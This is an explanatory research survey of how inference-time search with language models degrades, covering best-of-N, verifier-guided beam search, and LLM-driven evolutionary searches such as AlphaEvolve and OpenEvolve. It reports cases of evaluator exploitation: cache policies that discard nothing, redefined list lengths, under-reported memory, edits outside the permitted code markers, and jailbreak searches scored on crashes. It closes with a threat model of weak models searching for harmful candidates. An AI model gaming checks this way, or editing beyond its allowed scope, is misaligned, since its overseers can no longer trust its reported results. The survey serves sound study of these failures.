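Inference-time search with language models can get worse as the budget grows. If the system keeps the answer that a trained model scores highest, accuracy may peak and then fall, as MuZero's scores did in some Atari games. More attempts usually raise accuracy until it levels off if the system instead accepts or rejects each answer with a fixed test. A checker that never accepts a wrong answer removes the main cause of decline. In other experiments, accuracy was still rising at the largest budget.

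### Three ways to spend the budget

Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question many times. The answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random. Researchers often measure the result by coverage, the share of questions for which at least one answer is correct. Coverage can't fall as the number of samples grows, but a correct answer is useful only if the system can identify it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, reached 98% coverage on competition problems from the MATH collection with thousands of samples, but its most common answer was right only about 43% of the time.

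Extra samples also help less than the model's average success rate suggests. The model solved MATH problems in 27% of its tries on average. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries. It solved only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

In best-of-N, the system generates N complete answers, scores them, usually with a reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. A related method, resampling, generates answers until one passes a check, such as a set of unit tests for a program. The budget in both cases is the number of answers.

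Step-level beam search applies the verifier to unfinished answers. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) describes a version in which the model might write 64 possible first steps and the system keeps the eight that the verifier scores highest. The model then writes eight continuations of each, making 64 again, and the process repeats until all eight solutions are complete. This resembles beam search in translation, except that the system adds a whole step of reasoning at a time and a separate model supplies the scores.

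### Wrong answers that pass the test

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied resampling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used each set's original unit tests as the verifier and many more hidden tests to decide whether a program was correct. One task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program first converted every number to an integer, so it passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed the hidden ones.

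Iyengar's paper gives a formula for how such errors limit a search. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and a test passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. The chance that an answer is correct and passes is a = 0.2, and the chance that it passes at all is s = 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.24. If the system generates N answers and picks at random among those that pass, its chance of returning a correct one is

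(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

This is 20% for one answer, 62% for five and 83.0% for 20. It cannot exceed a/s, which is 83.3%, however large the budget. If the model were right only 1% of the time, the limit would be 17%.

For any one question, the formula's value never falls as N grows. A pass/fail test gives every passing answer the same score, so a larger search can't favour the most extreme errors, as it does when it maximises a numerical score.

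The ceiling can still be low. Stroebl and colleagues found that even with unlimited samples, many weaker models could not match a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o. GenProg's software repairs are a more extreme case of the same problem, since nearly all of them were wrong despite passing the tests.

### When a wrong answer has a cost

More tries can do harm if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Suppose half of a developer's questions are easy, with a 50% chance of a correct answer on each try, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. The test again passes 5% of wrong answers. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer that passes loses one, and giving up scores zero. The average score is 0.22 points with one try per question, 0.36 with up to four tries and 0.12 with up to 100. Four tries are enough for nearly all the easy questions, so further tries go mostly to the hard ones, where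 five out of six passing answers are wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern on HumanEval with models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with the number of tries for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, so the Code Llama models could use more tries when the penalty was lower.

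The larger search here answers questions that a smaller one would have left unanswered, and most of these additional answers are wrong. This differs from the earlier simulator-bug example, where the larger search replaced a good candidate with a bad one.

### When the highest score wins

Best-of-N can return worse answers as N grows. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *ROC-n-reroll* that the method's accuracy depends only on how often the model is right and on the verifier's ROC curve. This curve shows the share of correct answers and the share of wrong answers that the verifier would accept at each possible pass mark.

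With a very large N, only the highest scores matter. Let π be the model's accuracy on a single try, and let r be how many times likelier a correct answer is than a wrong one to get one of the very highest scores. As N grows, accuracy approaches

rπ / (rπ + 1 − π)

For a model that is right 30% of the time, the limit is 81% if r = 10, 30% if r = 1 and 4% if r = 0.1. A huge search is therefore no better than a single try when r = 1, and worse when r = 0.1. Accuracy can fall this way even with a verifier that ranks most answers well, when a few wrong answers get the highest scores. Heavy-tailed errors have the same effect. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy can't fall as N grows if higher-scoring answers are always at least as likely to be correct.

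They also prove that results at small budgets can't be used to predict results at large ones. On one question from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, they used several verifiers to choose among answers from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Accuracy was almost the same with every verifier up to N = 3 and then diverged. Across all of GSM8K, a verifier with 4 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion at small budgets but fell behind at larger ones. A developer who tests only small searches can miss this difference, just as they can miss the rare simulator bug.

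In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four ways the true score can change as N grows: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. When it rises and then falls, they call the value of N at the peak the "hacking threshold".

Their theorem that the curve turns at most once for any bounded true score is too broad. Suppose an answer is correct if the reward model ranks it in the bottom half or between the 90th and 95th percentiles, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-N is then right 55% of the time with one sample, 21% with five, 26% with 13 and 7% with 50, so accuracy falls, rises and falls again. The four shapes do cover cases where the average true score changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

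In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy score misleading only for the top 5% of answers. A search of 50 samples has a 92% chance of including at least one of these. With about 50 samples or more, choosing less strictly among them gave a true score about 10% higher than best-of-N did. They also trained small reward models on noisy preferences from a larger one, whose scores they treated as the truth. In some of these runs, the true score rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. To find the point where it starts to fall, a developer needs true scores for a sample of answers, which may be expensive.

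Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any method could do with a flawed reward model. They use the word coverage for a number C, which is large when the model rarely writes the good answers. If good answers make up 1% of its output, C is 100. For any method, they show that there is a case in which it loses at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

compared with always giving good answers, where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the model's ordinary output. If true scores run from 0 to 1 and ε² is 0.01, the loss is at least 0.25 when C = 100. A larger search can't remove this loss. The reward model may be fairly accurate on ordinary answers but, like a learned simulator, wrong about the rare ones that the search is looking for. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) combines this approach with the ROC curve to calculate exactly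 how far a sampling method falls short.

Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-N gets worse beyond a critical N, and they offer an alternative that doesn't. It limits how far the selected response can depart from the model's usual output, somewhat as a quantilizer does. On GSM8K, best-of-N improved and then declined, but the new method didn't.

### Searching step by step

Yu, Li and Wang compared step-level beam search with repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. They tried two kinds of verifier, outcome value models, which estimate the chance that an unfinished solution will lead to the right answer, and process reward models, which score each step for correctness.

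On GSM8K, search with the process reward model led the other method in coverage by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one solution. It had fallen behind when each produced 16, and it trailed by about five points at 32. The reversals were larger on MATH, a harder set of problems with five difficulty levels. With DeepSeekMath and the process reward model, guided search led by 8.5 points on the easiest level and 2.5 on the hardest when each method produced one solution. At 32 solutions, it trailed by 11.6 points on the easiest level and 37.8 on the hardest.

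Although the advantage of guided search fell, its coverage was still growing, only more slowly. The evidence of harm was clearer when the search kept eight paths at each step and the verifier chose them from a larger number of candidates. As that number increased, coverage failed to improve and sometimes fell.

Measuring coverage favours repeated sampling, which doesn't have to choose a single answer at the end. But the comparison also favours guided search, because it doesn't count all the text the model generated. The model wrote eight candidate steps for every path that the search kept, and counting them all would put guided search further behind for the same amount of computation.

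Most failures came from the verifier. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with the outcome value model, the system had discarded every path that could still have led to the right answer. Even a good verifier can make this mistake over a long solution. If it keeps at least one promising path 95% of the time at each of 20 steps, and its mistakes are independent, a promising path survives to the end only 36% of the time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* describes the same amplification of small errors, which resembles how prediction errors compound in a learned simulator. Rule learners had a related difficulty judging unfinished rules.

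### How wide should the search be?

Dalal and colleagues derive a limit on the number of candidates from the verifier's accuracy. They suppose that one candidate at a given step is correct and the rest are wrong, that its true quality is higher by Δ, and that every score contains a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The best-scoring wrong candidate benefits from the optimizer's curse. With n candidates, its score is too high by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) on average. This overestimate equals the quality gap when

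n = 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²)

The limit n is about 2.6 if the gap is as large as the typical error, 8.4 if it is twice the error, and 91 if it is three times the error. In the paper's version of beam search, a width of k produces k² candidates at each step, so these limits correspond to maximum widths of 1, 2 and 9. A modest improvement in the verifier therefore allows a much wider search.

The experiment covered widths from 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. One verifier used perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the language model. The other was a process reward model. The table shows average accuracy. At width 1, the system makes no selection, so differences between the two width-1 columns come from chance.

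| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

With perplexity as the verifier, a wider search didn't help Qwen, and the other two models did worse. Those two drops are small compared with the variation between subjects and runs, so they could be due to chance. With the process reward model, all three models did best at the largest width, so the experiment didn't test widths large enough to make the better verifier fail.

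The formula gives the limit up to which improvement is guaranteed, but a wider search may still help beyond it. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, both the overestimate and the winner's true score grew with the budget. If the drops with perplexity are real, they suggest that perplexity's errors favour wrong steps, perhaps because fluent text scores well whether or not it is right.

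When the top two candidates' scores are very close, the verifier has little basis for choosing between them, and a wider search is unlikely to help. Checking for this suggested warning sign takes little compute and requires no correct answers. In biology questions with Mistral and perplexity, the top two scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of selections. In one case, the search rejected a path to the correct answer because its score was lower by 0.009.

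### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Planners with learned simulators can penalize uncertain predictions, and the same idea works for language models. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict part of a reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network usually predicts poorly on answers unlike those in its training data, so the system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score before choosing the highest-scoring answer.

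They tested this with answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and budgets of up to 512 samples. They trained the small network only on GSM8K but also used it on MATH-500 (500 MATH problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any budget, followed by the accuracy at 512 samples.

| Basis for choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
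| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. The paper describes accuracy there as rising steadily with N, but the table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. The penalty prevented less of the decline on the other two sets when the system combined it with the reward model. On those sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best, which suggests that the reward model's scores were reducing accuracy.

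In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first among 1,000. The answer, to a question about laundry, was long and carefully laid out, but it confused two people's loads and gave 50 pounds instead of 100. The penalty moved it down to 996th. The answer also ignored the required format, so some of the gain may come from choosing answers in the expected format rather than from better reasoning.

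As with planners, such a penalty can also reject good but unusual answers. Yu, Wu and Block criticize Huang and colleagues' method for this, and say it seldom beats best-of-N run at its best budget.

### Searches that kept improving

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that a larger search can keep helping. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 answers to each question, then judged each answer repeatedly. The system averaged the judgements and compared close contenders directly. The table shows how many questions each method got right on four sets, including AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

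| Method | AIME | MATH | LiveBench Math | LiveBench Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 of 15 | 426 of 500 | 104 of 200 | 63 of 140 |
| Most common of 200 answers | 4 of 15 | 460 of 500 | 118 of 200 | 75 of 140 |
| Best of 200 after checking | 8 of 15 | 467 of 500 | 135 of 200 | 97 of 140 |

Taking the most common of 1,000 answers was hardly better than taking the most common of 200. When the answers were also checked, results were still improving at 200, and the gains were largest when the number of answers and checks increased together.

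On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 answers was correct and 124 were the same wrong answer, so a vote would have chosen that wrong answer. In the checks, the correct answer had an average score of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the highest-scoring wrong answer and 0.36 for the most common one.

Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of sampled answers, even though the verifier had more wrong answers to reject. They measured this on questions for which at least one sampled answer was correct, leaving out those that a vote already solved. They suggest that a larger sample is more likely to include a correct answer with clear and complete reasoning, which is easier to check. In ROC terms, correct answers were unusually common among the highest scores, so a larger search could rely on those scores. Go programs benefit from more search for a similar reason, since their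 value networks are accurate in most positions.

These gains required a lot of checking. In the experiments that varied the budget, the model judged each answer up to 50 times, so 200 answers took up to 10,000 judgements. The model also checked answers poorly without careful instructions. The main results come from a single run, and AIME has only 15 questions, so small differences there mean little.

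More checking doesn't always help, because judges can make the same mistake. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500. At least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Replacing one judgement with a majority vote of nine changed the final success rate by between −0.3 and 0.1 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change added 1.2 points with four answers to choose from and 4.8 points with 64. Ensembles of learned simulators have the same limitation.

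### Checkers that don't accept wrong answers

In mathematics, a system can ask the model for a formal proof and check every logical step with a program called a proof assistant. Stroebl and colleagues classify proof checkers as verifiers without false positives, because a proof that passes is correct. So a equals s in Iyengar's formula, and the ceiling rises to 100%. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an acceptable proof, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 5,000 give 99.3%.

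The checker may still reject a sound argument or run out of time, but the search then usually just needs more attempts. A larger budget is therefore safe, as it is in a board game when the search reaches the end of the game. It helps only if the model has some chance of finding a proof.

Someone also has to formalize the theorem correctly. If the formal statement accidentally omits a condition that makes the problem hard, the search may return a valid proof of something trivial, which is the same kind of failure as in the narrow footbridge example.

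### Stronger models and longer tasks

Most of these experiments used small or older models. Iyengar covers a wider range, using published results from 26 models and from software agents, which edit and run code over many steps. In one set of results, an agent with 32 billion parameters tried to fix real software problems, and a language model acting as a verifier scored each fix for correctness. With a single attempt, rejecting fixes that scored below a threshold of 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier discarded good fixes and the agent had no second try. With four or more attempts, a fairly strict threshold worked better, so the right threshold depends on the search budget.

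A verifier can also miss a larger share of a stronger model's mistakes. HumanEval's original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Stronger models probably make subtler mistakes, which simple tests are less likely to catch.

Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, so their ceilings can still be higher. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and a weak one 10%, and the tests pass every correct program. With those two error rates, wrong programs make up about 3% of the strong model's passing programs and 12% of the weak model's.

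When the pass mark stayed the same, 16 of the 19 reward models that Iyengar examined on MATH-500 also passed more wrong answers from the stronger of two versions of Llama 3.1. That number fell to nine when he set a separate pass mark for each version so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Developers can adjust a pass mark this way when they change models, but unit tests have no such setting, so developers would have to write better tests.

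## Do evolutionary searches driven by language models exploit their evaluators?

A language model can also write the mutations in an evolutionary search over programs. Such searches have exploited gaps in their evaluators, sometimes within a few hundred candidates. Researchers have rarely varied the search budget to measure its effect, but one long run found a good program and later replaced it with an exploit.

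### When a language model writes the mutations

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to drive an evolutionary search, and OpenEvolve is an open-source version of it. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) explain that an AlphaEvolve user supplies a description of the problem, a simple initial program and a function that scores programs. In each iteration, the system chooses a program from its archive, favouring high scorers, and puts its code in a prompt with a few other programs. The language model writes an edit to the chosen program. The system applies the edit, scores the new program and adds it to the archive if the score is high enough.

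GenProg, the older program-repair system, could only delete, copy and move existing code. A language model can write new code that suits the task, so it produces fewer useless candidates. It can also make several changes at once that work only in combination. In the earlier example of a bug that required four changes, a model that has learned how they fit together may write all four in a single edit. Dharna and colleagues argue that language models can make the old failures of optimisation worse.

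### A cache that kept everything

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to reduce the memory language models need. While a model reads a prompt, it stores data about every token in its key-value cache, which for a long prompt can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy chooses which tokens' data to discard. During the search, every policy had to discard 83% of the cache. A policy's score depended on how well Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then did tasks such as finding facts in a text of about 4,000 tokens.

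Each policy rated every token and returned a list of the k tokens to keep in the cache. To make the list, it called a standard function that returns all the tokens with the k highest-rated at the end, and then took a slice containing only those k. In two of four runs, the language model wrote an edit that removed the slice, so the policy returned every token. Because the evaluator didn't check the length of the list, it kept the whole cache.

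Each run had 500 iterations. Poudel and colleagues then tested the winning policies on the full set of tasks, where they should have discarded 88% of the cache. Both scored 95.6, while an uncompressed cache scored 95.7. The loss looked suspiciously small, and inspecting the tokens showed that the policies had discarded nothing. With the slice restored, one policy scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. The best existing method scored 70.6. FRC, a policy that Poudel and colleagues developed in a separate series of searches, scored 84.6.

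The exploit had therefore hidden the difference between a fairly good policy and a very poor one. When a policy keeps every token, its ratings have no effect, so selection can't improve them. A valid policy would also have had almost no chance of displacing the exploit, because it would have had to discard most of the cache and still perform as well as the full one.

In all four runs, no program used any of the three attention measurements that FRC relies on, although the interface provided them. Using them meant writing a different formula, which was a larger change than the one small deletion the exploit required.

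### The run of 1,500 iterations

Poudel and colleagues then rewrote the starting program so that only the rating formula was inside the markers for code the language model was allowed to edit. They started three runs of 1,500 iterations, and one finished. At iteration 1,073, its best program scored 90.7, close to FRC's 91.2 on the same task. At iteration 1,264, a program that scored 95.6 replaced it. This program was again missing the slice, this time from code outside the markers.

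The markers did not protect that code because OpenEvolve applied edits wherever the text matched. Its default prompt also included no instruction to the language model that any code was off limits. A check on the list's length would have rejected the program anyway, so this run evidently had no such check.

At iteration 1,200, the run had a policy nearly as good as FRC. The rest of the search raised the proxy score by about five points but ended with a policy that saved no memory.

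One completed run can't show how likely the exploit was. A 500-iteration run with the same restricted layout ended at 90.1 without an exploit. This fits the idea that a longer search is riskier, but the difference could easily be chance. If every iteration had a 1 in 1,264 chance of producing the exploit, a run of 500 iterations would find it 33% of the time and a run of 1,500 would find it 69% of the time. The real chance could be much higher or lower. In the first set of runs, where the language model was free to edit the slice, 500 iterations were enough to find the exploit twice.

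### Evaluators that relied on the candidate's own figures

Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who created more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. One mathematician reported that a program had defined a new type of list and redefined its length. In Python, a program can do this by supplying its own code for computing the list's length. Suppose an evaluator checks every point in a list and then uses the list's length as the score. A list with one valid point would score 1,000 if that code returned 1,000.

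AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation function, but it can still exploit it if it relies on a number that the candidate's code supplies. The function would get the true number if it copied the points into an ordinary list before counting them.

*VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027) reports a similar fault when Claude Opus 4.5 evolved policies for an ordinary data cache, which keeps useful items in fast memory. Each policy had to report how much extra memory it used per item, so that the simulator could calculate when the cache was full. Several policies, including the best one, reported 16 bytes but used up to 40. According to the appendix, all 50 policies under-reported their memory.

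If each item takes 100 bytes and the cache holds 14,000, a policy that stores 40 extra bytes per item has room for 100 items. If the policy reports only 16 of those extra bytes, the simulator lets it store 120 items, so the cache can answer more requests. The language model may have added data without updating the figure, but selection favours such a mistake as much as a deliberate trick. The exploit had inflated the measured improvement, but after Dwivedula and colleagues corrected the figures, the best policy still beat a simple first-in, first-out cache by 1.2% to 13.7%, about as much as several hand-written policies did.

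They also gave Claude Code, an agent that can read files and run programs, ten attempts at the task. According to the appendix, none of Claude Code's policies under-reported memory, but several overwrote data they were only allowed to read. One policy could release the same piece of memory twice, which can crash a program. The evaluator missed this because it tested only one of the two ways to remove an item.

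### Missing work that counted as success

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured how often searches ended with an exploit. They examined 600 runs of 200 iterations each, on five tasks. In one task, a program had to schedule 300 database transactions as efficiently as possible. The highest-scoring program scheduled only three, and the scorer accepted it.

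The table shows how often a run's best program failed a direct check of its output. Cloudcast plans the cheapest way to send data to many places, and PRISM assigns work to the computers that run language models. The goal of the Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs affected |
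|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | No data sent | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | False prices | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn problem | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |

The false prices resembled the false memory figures. Cloudcast's simulator calculated the cost from prices the program submitted instead of from the network it had received. Rerunning the program gave the same wrong cost, and only a comparison with the original network exposed the error.

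Exploits can determine the reported result even when few runs end with one. If every run has a 3 in 120 chance of ending with an exploit, the best of 40 runs has a 64% chance of being an exploit. In transaction scheduling, the exploit made one search method look 5.06 times as good as independent sampling. After Oved and colleagues removed the exploit, the ratio was 1.02. They note that the search had found it early, so this case doesn't suggest that a long run was necessary.

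*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that used AlphaEvolve to improve the generation of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get harmful requests past a model's safeguards. Some of the evolved jailbreaks were so long that they crashed the server. This evaluator also counted a missing response as a success, until the researchers changed it to count as a failure.

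### A longer search that mostly helped

Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to evolve probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search tried about 2,500 designs. On separate test data, the starting probe had a weighted error of 3.53%, compared with 2.87% for a program from early in the search and 2.53% for one from the end. The longer search therefore seems to have improved the true score, although the uncertainty in these tests was fairly large.

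The score that guided the search did not include jailbreaks. The average error fell steadily, but on a set of known jailbreaks the starting probe missed 2.4%, the early program 42.3% and the late program 11.3%.

Some of the early gains in the guiding score came from noise. A probe's accuracy depends partly on the random seed used in training, so the search could favour a design that had scored well by chance. Kramár and colleagues reduced this further case of the optimizer's curse by training each design with several seeds.

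Late in the search, the best programs contained strange comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". Kramár and colleagues think these probably appeared because the language model had been prompted for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of. The comments are therefore poor evidence that long searches produce strange output without such a prompt.

### Checking outputs and restricting the code

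After finding the missing slice, Poudel and colleagues made the evaluator check that a policy returns the right number of tokens, that none appears twice and that all exist. A policy that fails is invalid and gets no score. These checks stop any policy that keeps too many tokens, however its code does so. They work because the requirement is easy to state exactly. Poudel and colleagues also proposed changing OpenEvolve to reject edits outside the markers.

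Some evaluators already include such checks. In the experiments by Oved and colleagues, the evaluators for the two mathematical tasks checked the outputs, and the audit found no exploits in either task. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes a search system based on OpenEvolve, tells designers to handle unusual cases in the evaluator by hand so that language models can't exploit them.

In Vulcan, a system by Dwivedula and colleagues, the language model writes only a small decision function, while trusted code manages memory and carries out the decision. The function's programming language doesn't let it allocate memory or run forever. This design removes the opportunity to under-report memory, but too much restriction can also prevent improvement. In one test, the model could only choose among eight items that a standard policy had already selected for removal, and the best result was almost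 the same as that policy's. Vulcan allows more freedom, and on some workloads its policies had up to half as many cache misses as the hand-written policies.

### Reviewing the experiment and the winners

AlphaEvolve's interface includes a critique agent, a language model that checks an experiment for known weaknesses before it starts. Bäuerle and colleagues say it was effective at identifying common exploits but give no detection rate. Exploits still often appeared during the search. Many users ran short experiments first, looked at the results and corrected the evaluator before a longer run. Kramár and colleagues recommend the same approach and also advise tracking measurements that the search doesn't optimize.

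*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that checks for exploits during the search. An agent can run and correct a program before submitting it. A second agent then reads the code of each scored program and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs that fail this review can't become parents.

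Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, where the score is the sum of the radii. Without the reviewer, runs with the stronger of two language models, GPT-5.2-Codex, produced scores above 10 billion. No packing can score more than 2.88, because the circles can't cover more area than the square. They discarded scores above 3 in these runs. This cutoff removes clearly impossible scores but would miss an exploit with a believable score, such as one that lets the circles overlap slightly.

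The reviewer flagged 7.8% of the stronger model's programs in one setup and 16.6% in another, where agents could also consult a record of earlier attempts. It flagged none from the weaker model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how many flags were wrong or how many exploits the reviewer missed, so its accuracy can't be judged from these figures.

The reviewer also used part of the token budget. For the stronger model without the record of earlier attempts, the best valid score was 2.63599 both with and without a reviewer. For the weaker model, it was 2.62721 with a reviewer and 2.63586 without one. Each setup had only two runs, so the experiment doesn't show that reviewing improved the best valid program. The reviewer helped more clearly by stopping impossible scores from winning.

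### Would random mutation have found these exploits?

Random mutation could have found several of these exploits. Dropping a slice is a deletion, and GenProg often deleted code. Evolutionary searches have also long exploited evaluators that reward missing work, such as the test that accepted an empty list as correctly sorted. But random edits would hardly ever produce a new type of list with a false length, because that takes several lines of code that fit together and match what the evaluator checks.

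The Vesper experiment offers some evidence that a more capable language model finds more exploits. The weaker model wrote only about 90 to 100 programs per run with a reviewer, but at a rate of 7.8% these would still have included about seven exploits. Its runs without a reviewer also produced no impossible scores. But the comparison covers only two models and one task. None of these studies ran random mutation and a language model against the same evaluator, so they can't show which finds exploits more often.

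### How much does the evolution contribute?

A language model might produce the same programs without evolution, by answering the original question many times independently. Researchers often test this by giving both methods the same number of candidates. Oved and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair because evolutionary candidates use more tokens. An evolutionary prompt contains the program to edit and part of the archive, while the prompt for an independent sample contains only the task description. With GPT-5 mini, an evolutionary candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000.

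A budget of 40 million tokens, for example, is enough for about 1,700 evolutionary candidates at 23,000 tokens each, or 8,000 independent samples at 5,000 tokens each.

Oved and colleagues compared three evolutionary methods with independent sampling at equal token budgets, after removing the exploits they had found. The table shows how much higher evolution's best score was than independent sampling's, as a range across the three methods. The researchers tested the second and third language models on only some of the tasks.

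| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% | – |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% | – |
| Cloudcast | −1% to 5% | – | 53% to 59% |
| Transaction scheduling | 2% to 4% | – | 15% to 25% |
| PRISM | 0% | – | 6% to 15% |

How much evolution helped depended on both the task and the model. With GPT-5 mini, it added little except on the Heilbronn problem, where repeated improvements to a good program kept raising the score. It added much more with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same three systems tasks.

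The comparison also somewhat favours sampling because it stopped at 28 to 48 million tokens, when the independent samples ran out. By then sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still getting better.

Counting candidates can also understate how much a system searched. Vesper used about 90,000 tokens on each of 452 programs and reached 2.63599 in circle packing. OpenEvolve, with the same language model and total budget, wrote 1,510 programs and reached 2.54142. Vesper's agents could test and correct a program before submitting it, so the count of 452 leaves out a good deal of their search.

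Independent sampling can also return an exploit, since it too keeps the highest-scoring candidate. But it doesn't build later candidates from earlier ones, so an exploit in one sample doesn't affect the others. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, evolution had copied the exploit so widely that the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used it. Oved and colleagues dropped that run and two others because none of the top-scoring programs in those three runs was valid.

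## Do these cases show that a large search by a weak model could be dangerous?

Search can make up for a weak source of candidates. Random changes and selection produced a working circuit, and a language model that usually fails a problem may solve it once in a hundred tries. If search can find dangerous candidates in the same way, developers can't assume that a system is safe because the model inside it is weak. The argument needs four premises:

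1. A weak model will produce the candidates needed to do harm if a system samples it often enough.
2. The evaluator has errors that those candidates can exploit.
3. A larger search budget makes the system more likely to find and choose such a candidate.
4. The exploit does harm outside the simulator.

A weak model here means one that would almost never produce such a candidate in one try. A single candidate also has to satisfy all four premises. The program that passed a sorting test by returning an empty list was an exploit, but it could hardly have hurt anyone. The cases so far are strong evidence that evaluators have errors that a search can find, and mixed evidence that searches with larger budgets find them. They are much weaker evidence that such a search could be dangerous, because few of the exploits had any effect outside a simulator or a test.

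### Can a weak model produce the candidates?

A system can't select a candidate that its model never produces, however large the budget and however bad the evaluator. In theory, a language model could write any text, since it gives every possible token some probability, but a particular text may take an absurd number of samples to appear. If a harmful program is 200 tokens long and the model gives each of the right tokens a probability of 0.5, the program will appear about once in 10⁶⁰ samples. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens, which makes some texts impossible. Feedback that confirms each correct step can greatly reduce the number of samples needed, as in the earlier example of a bug that required four changes.

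*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured how much language models gain from larger budgets. Models could submit answers repeatedly, and on most tasks a run counted as successful if any of its answers was correct. The results therefore show what the models could produce, but not whether a system could have picked out the right answer. The table gives the average gain across six models.

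| Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

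A budget more than 600 times the usual one hardly helped on HealthBench. Ten times the usual budget helped a lot on FrontierMath, but that result comes from only 12 problems. The gains in hacking are more relevant to danger. All ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens on 71 exercises that required breaking into a computer system and retrieving a hidden piece of text.

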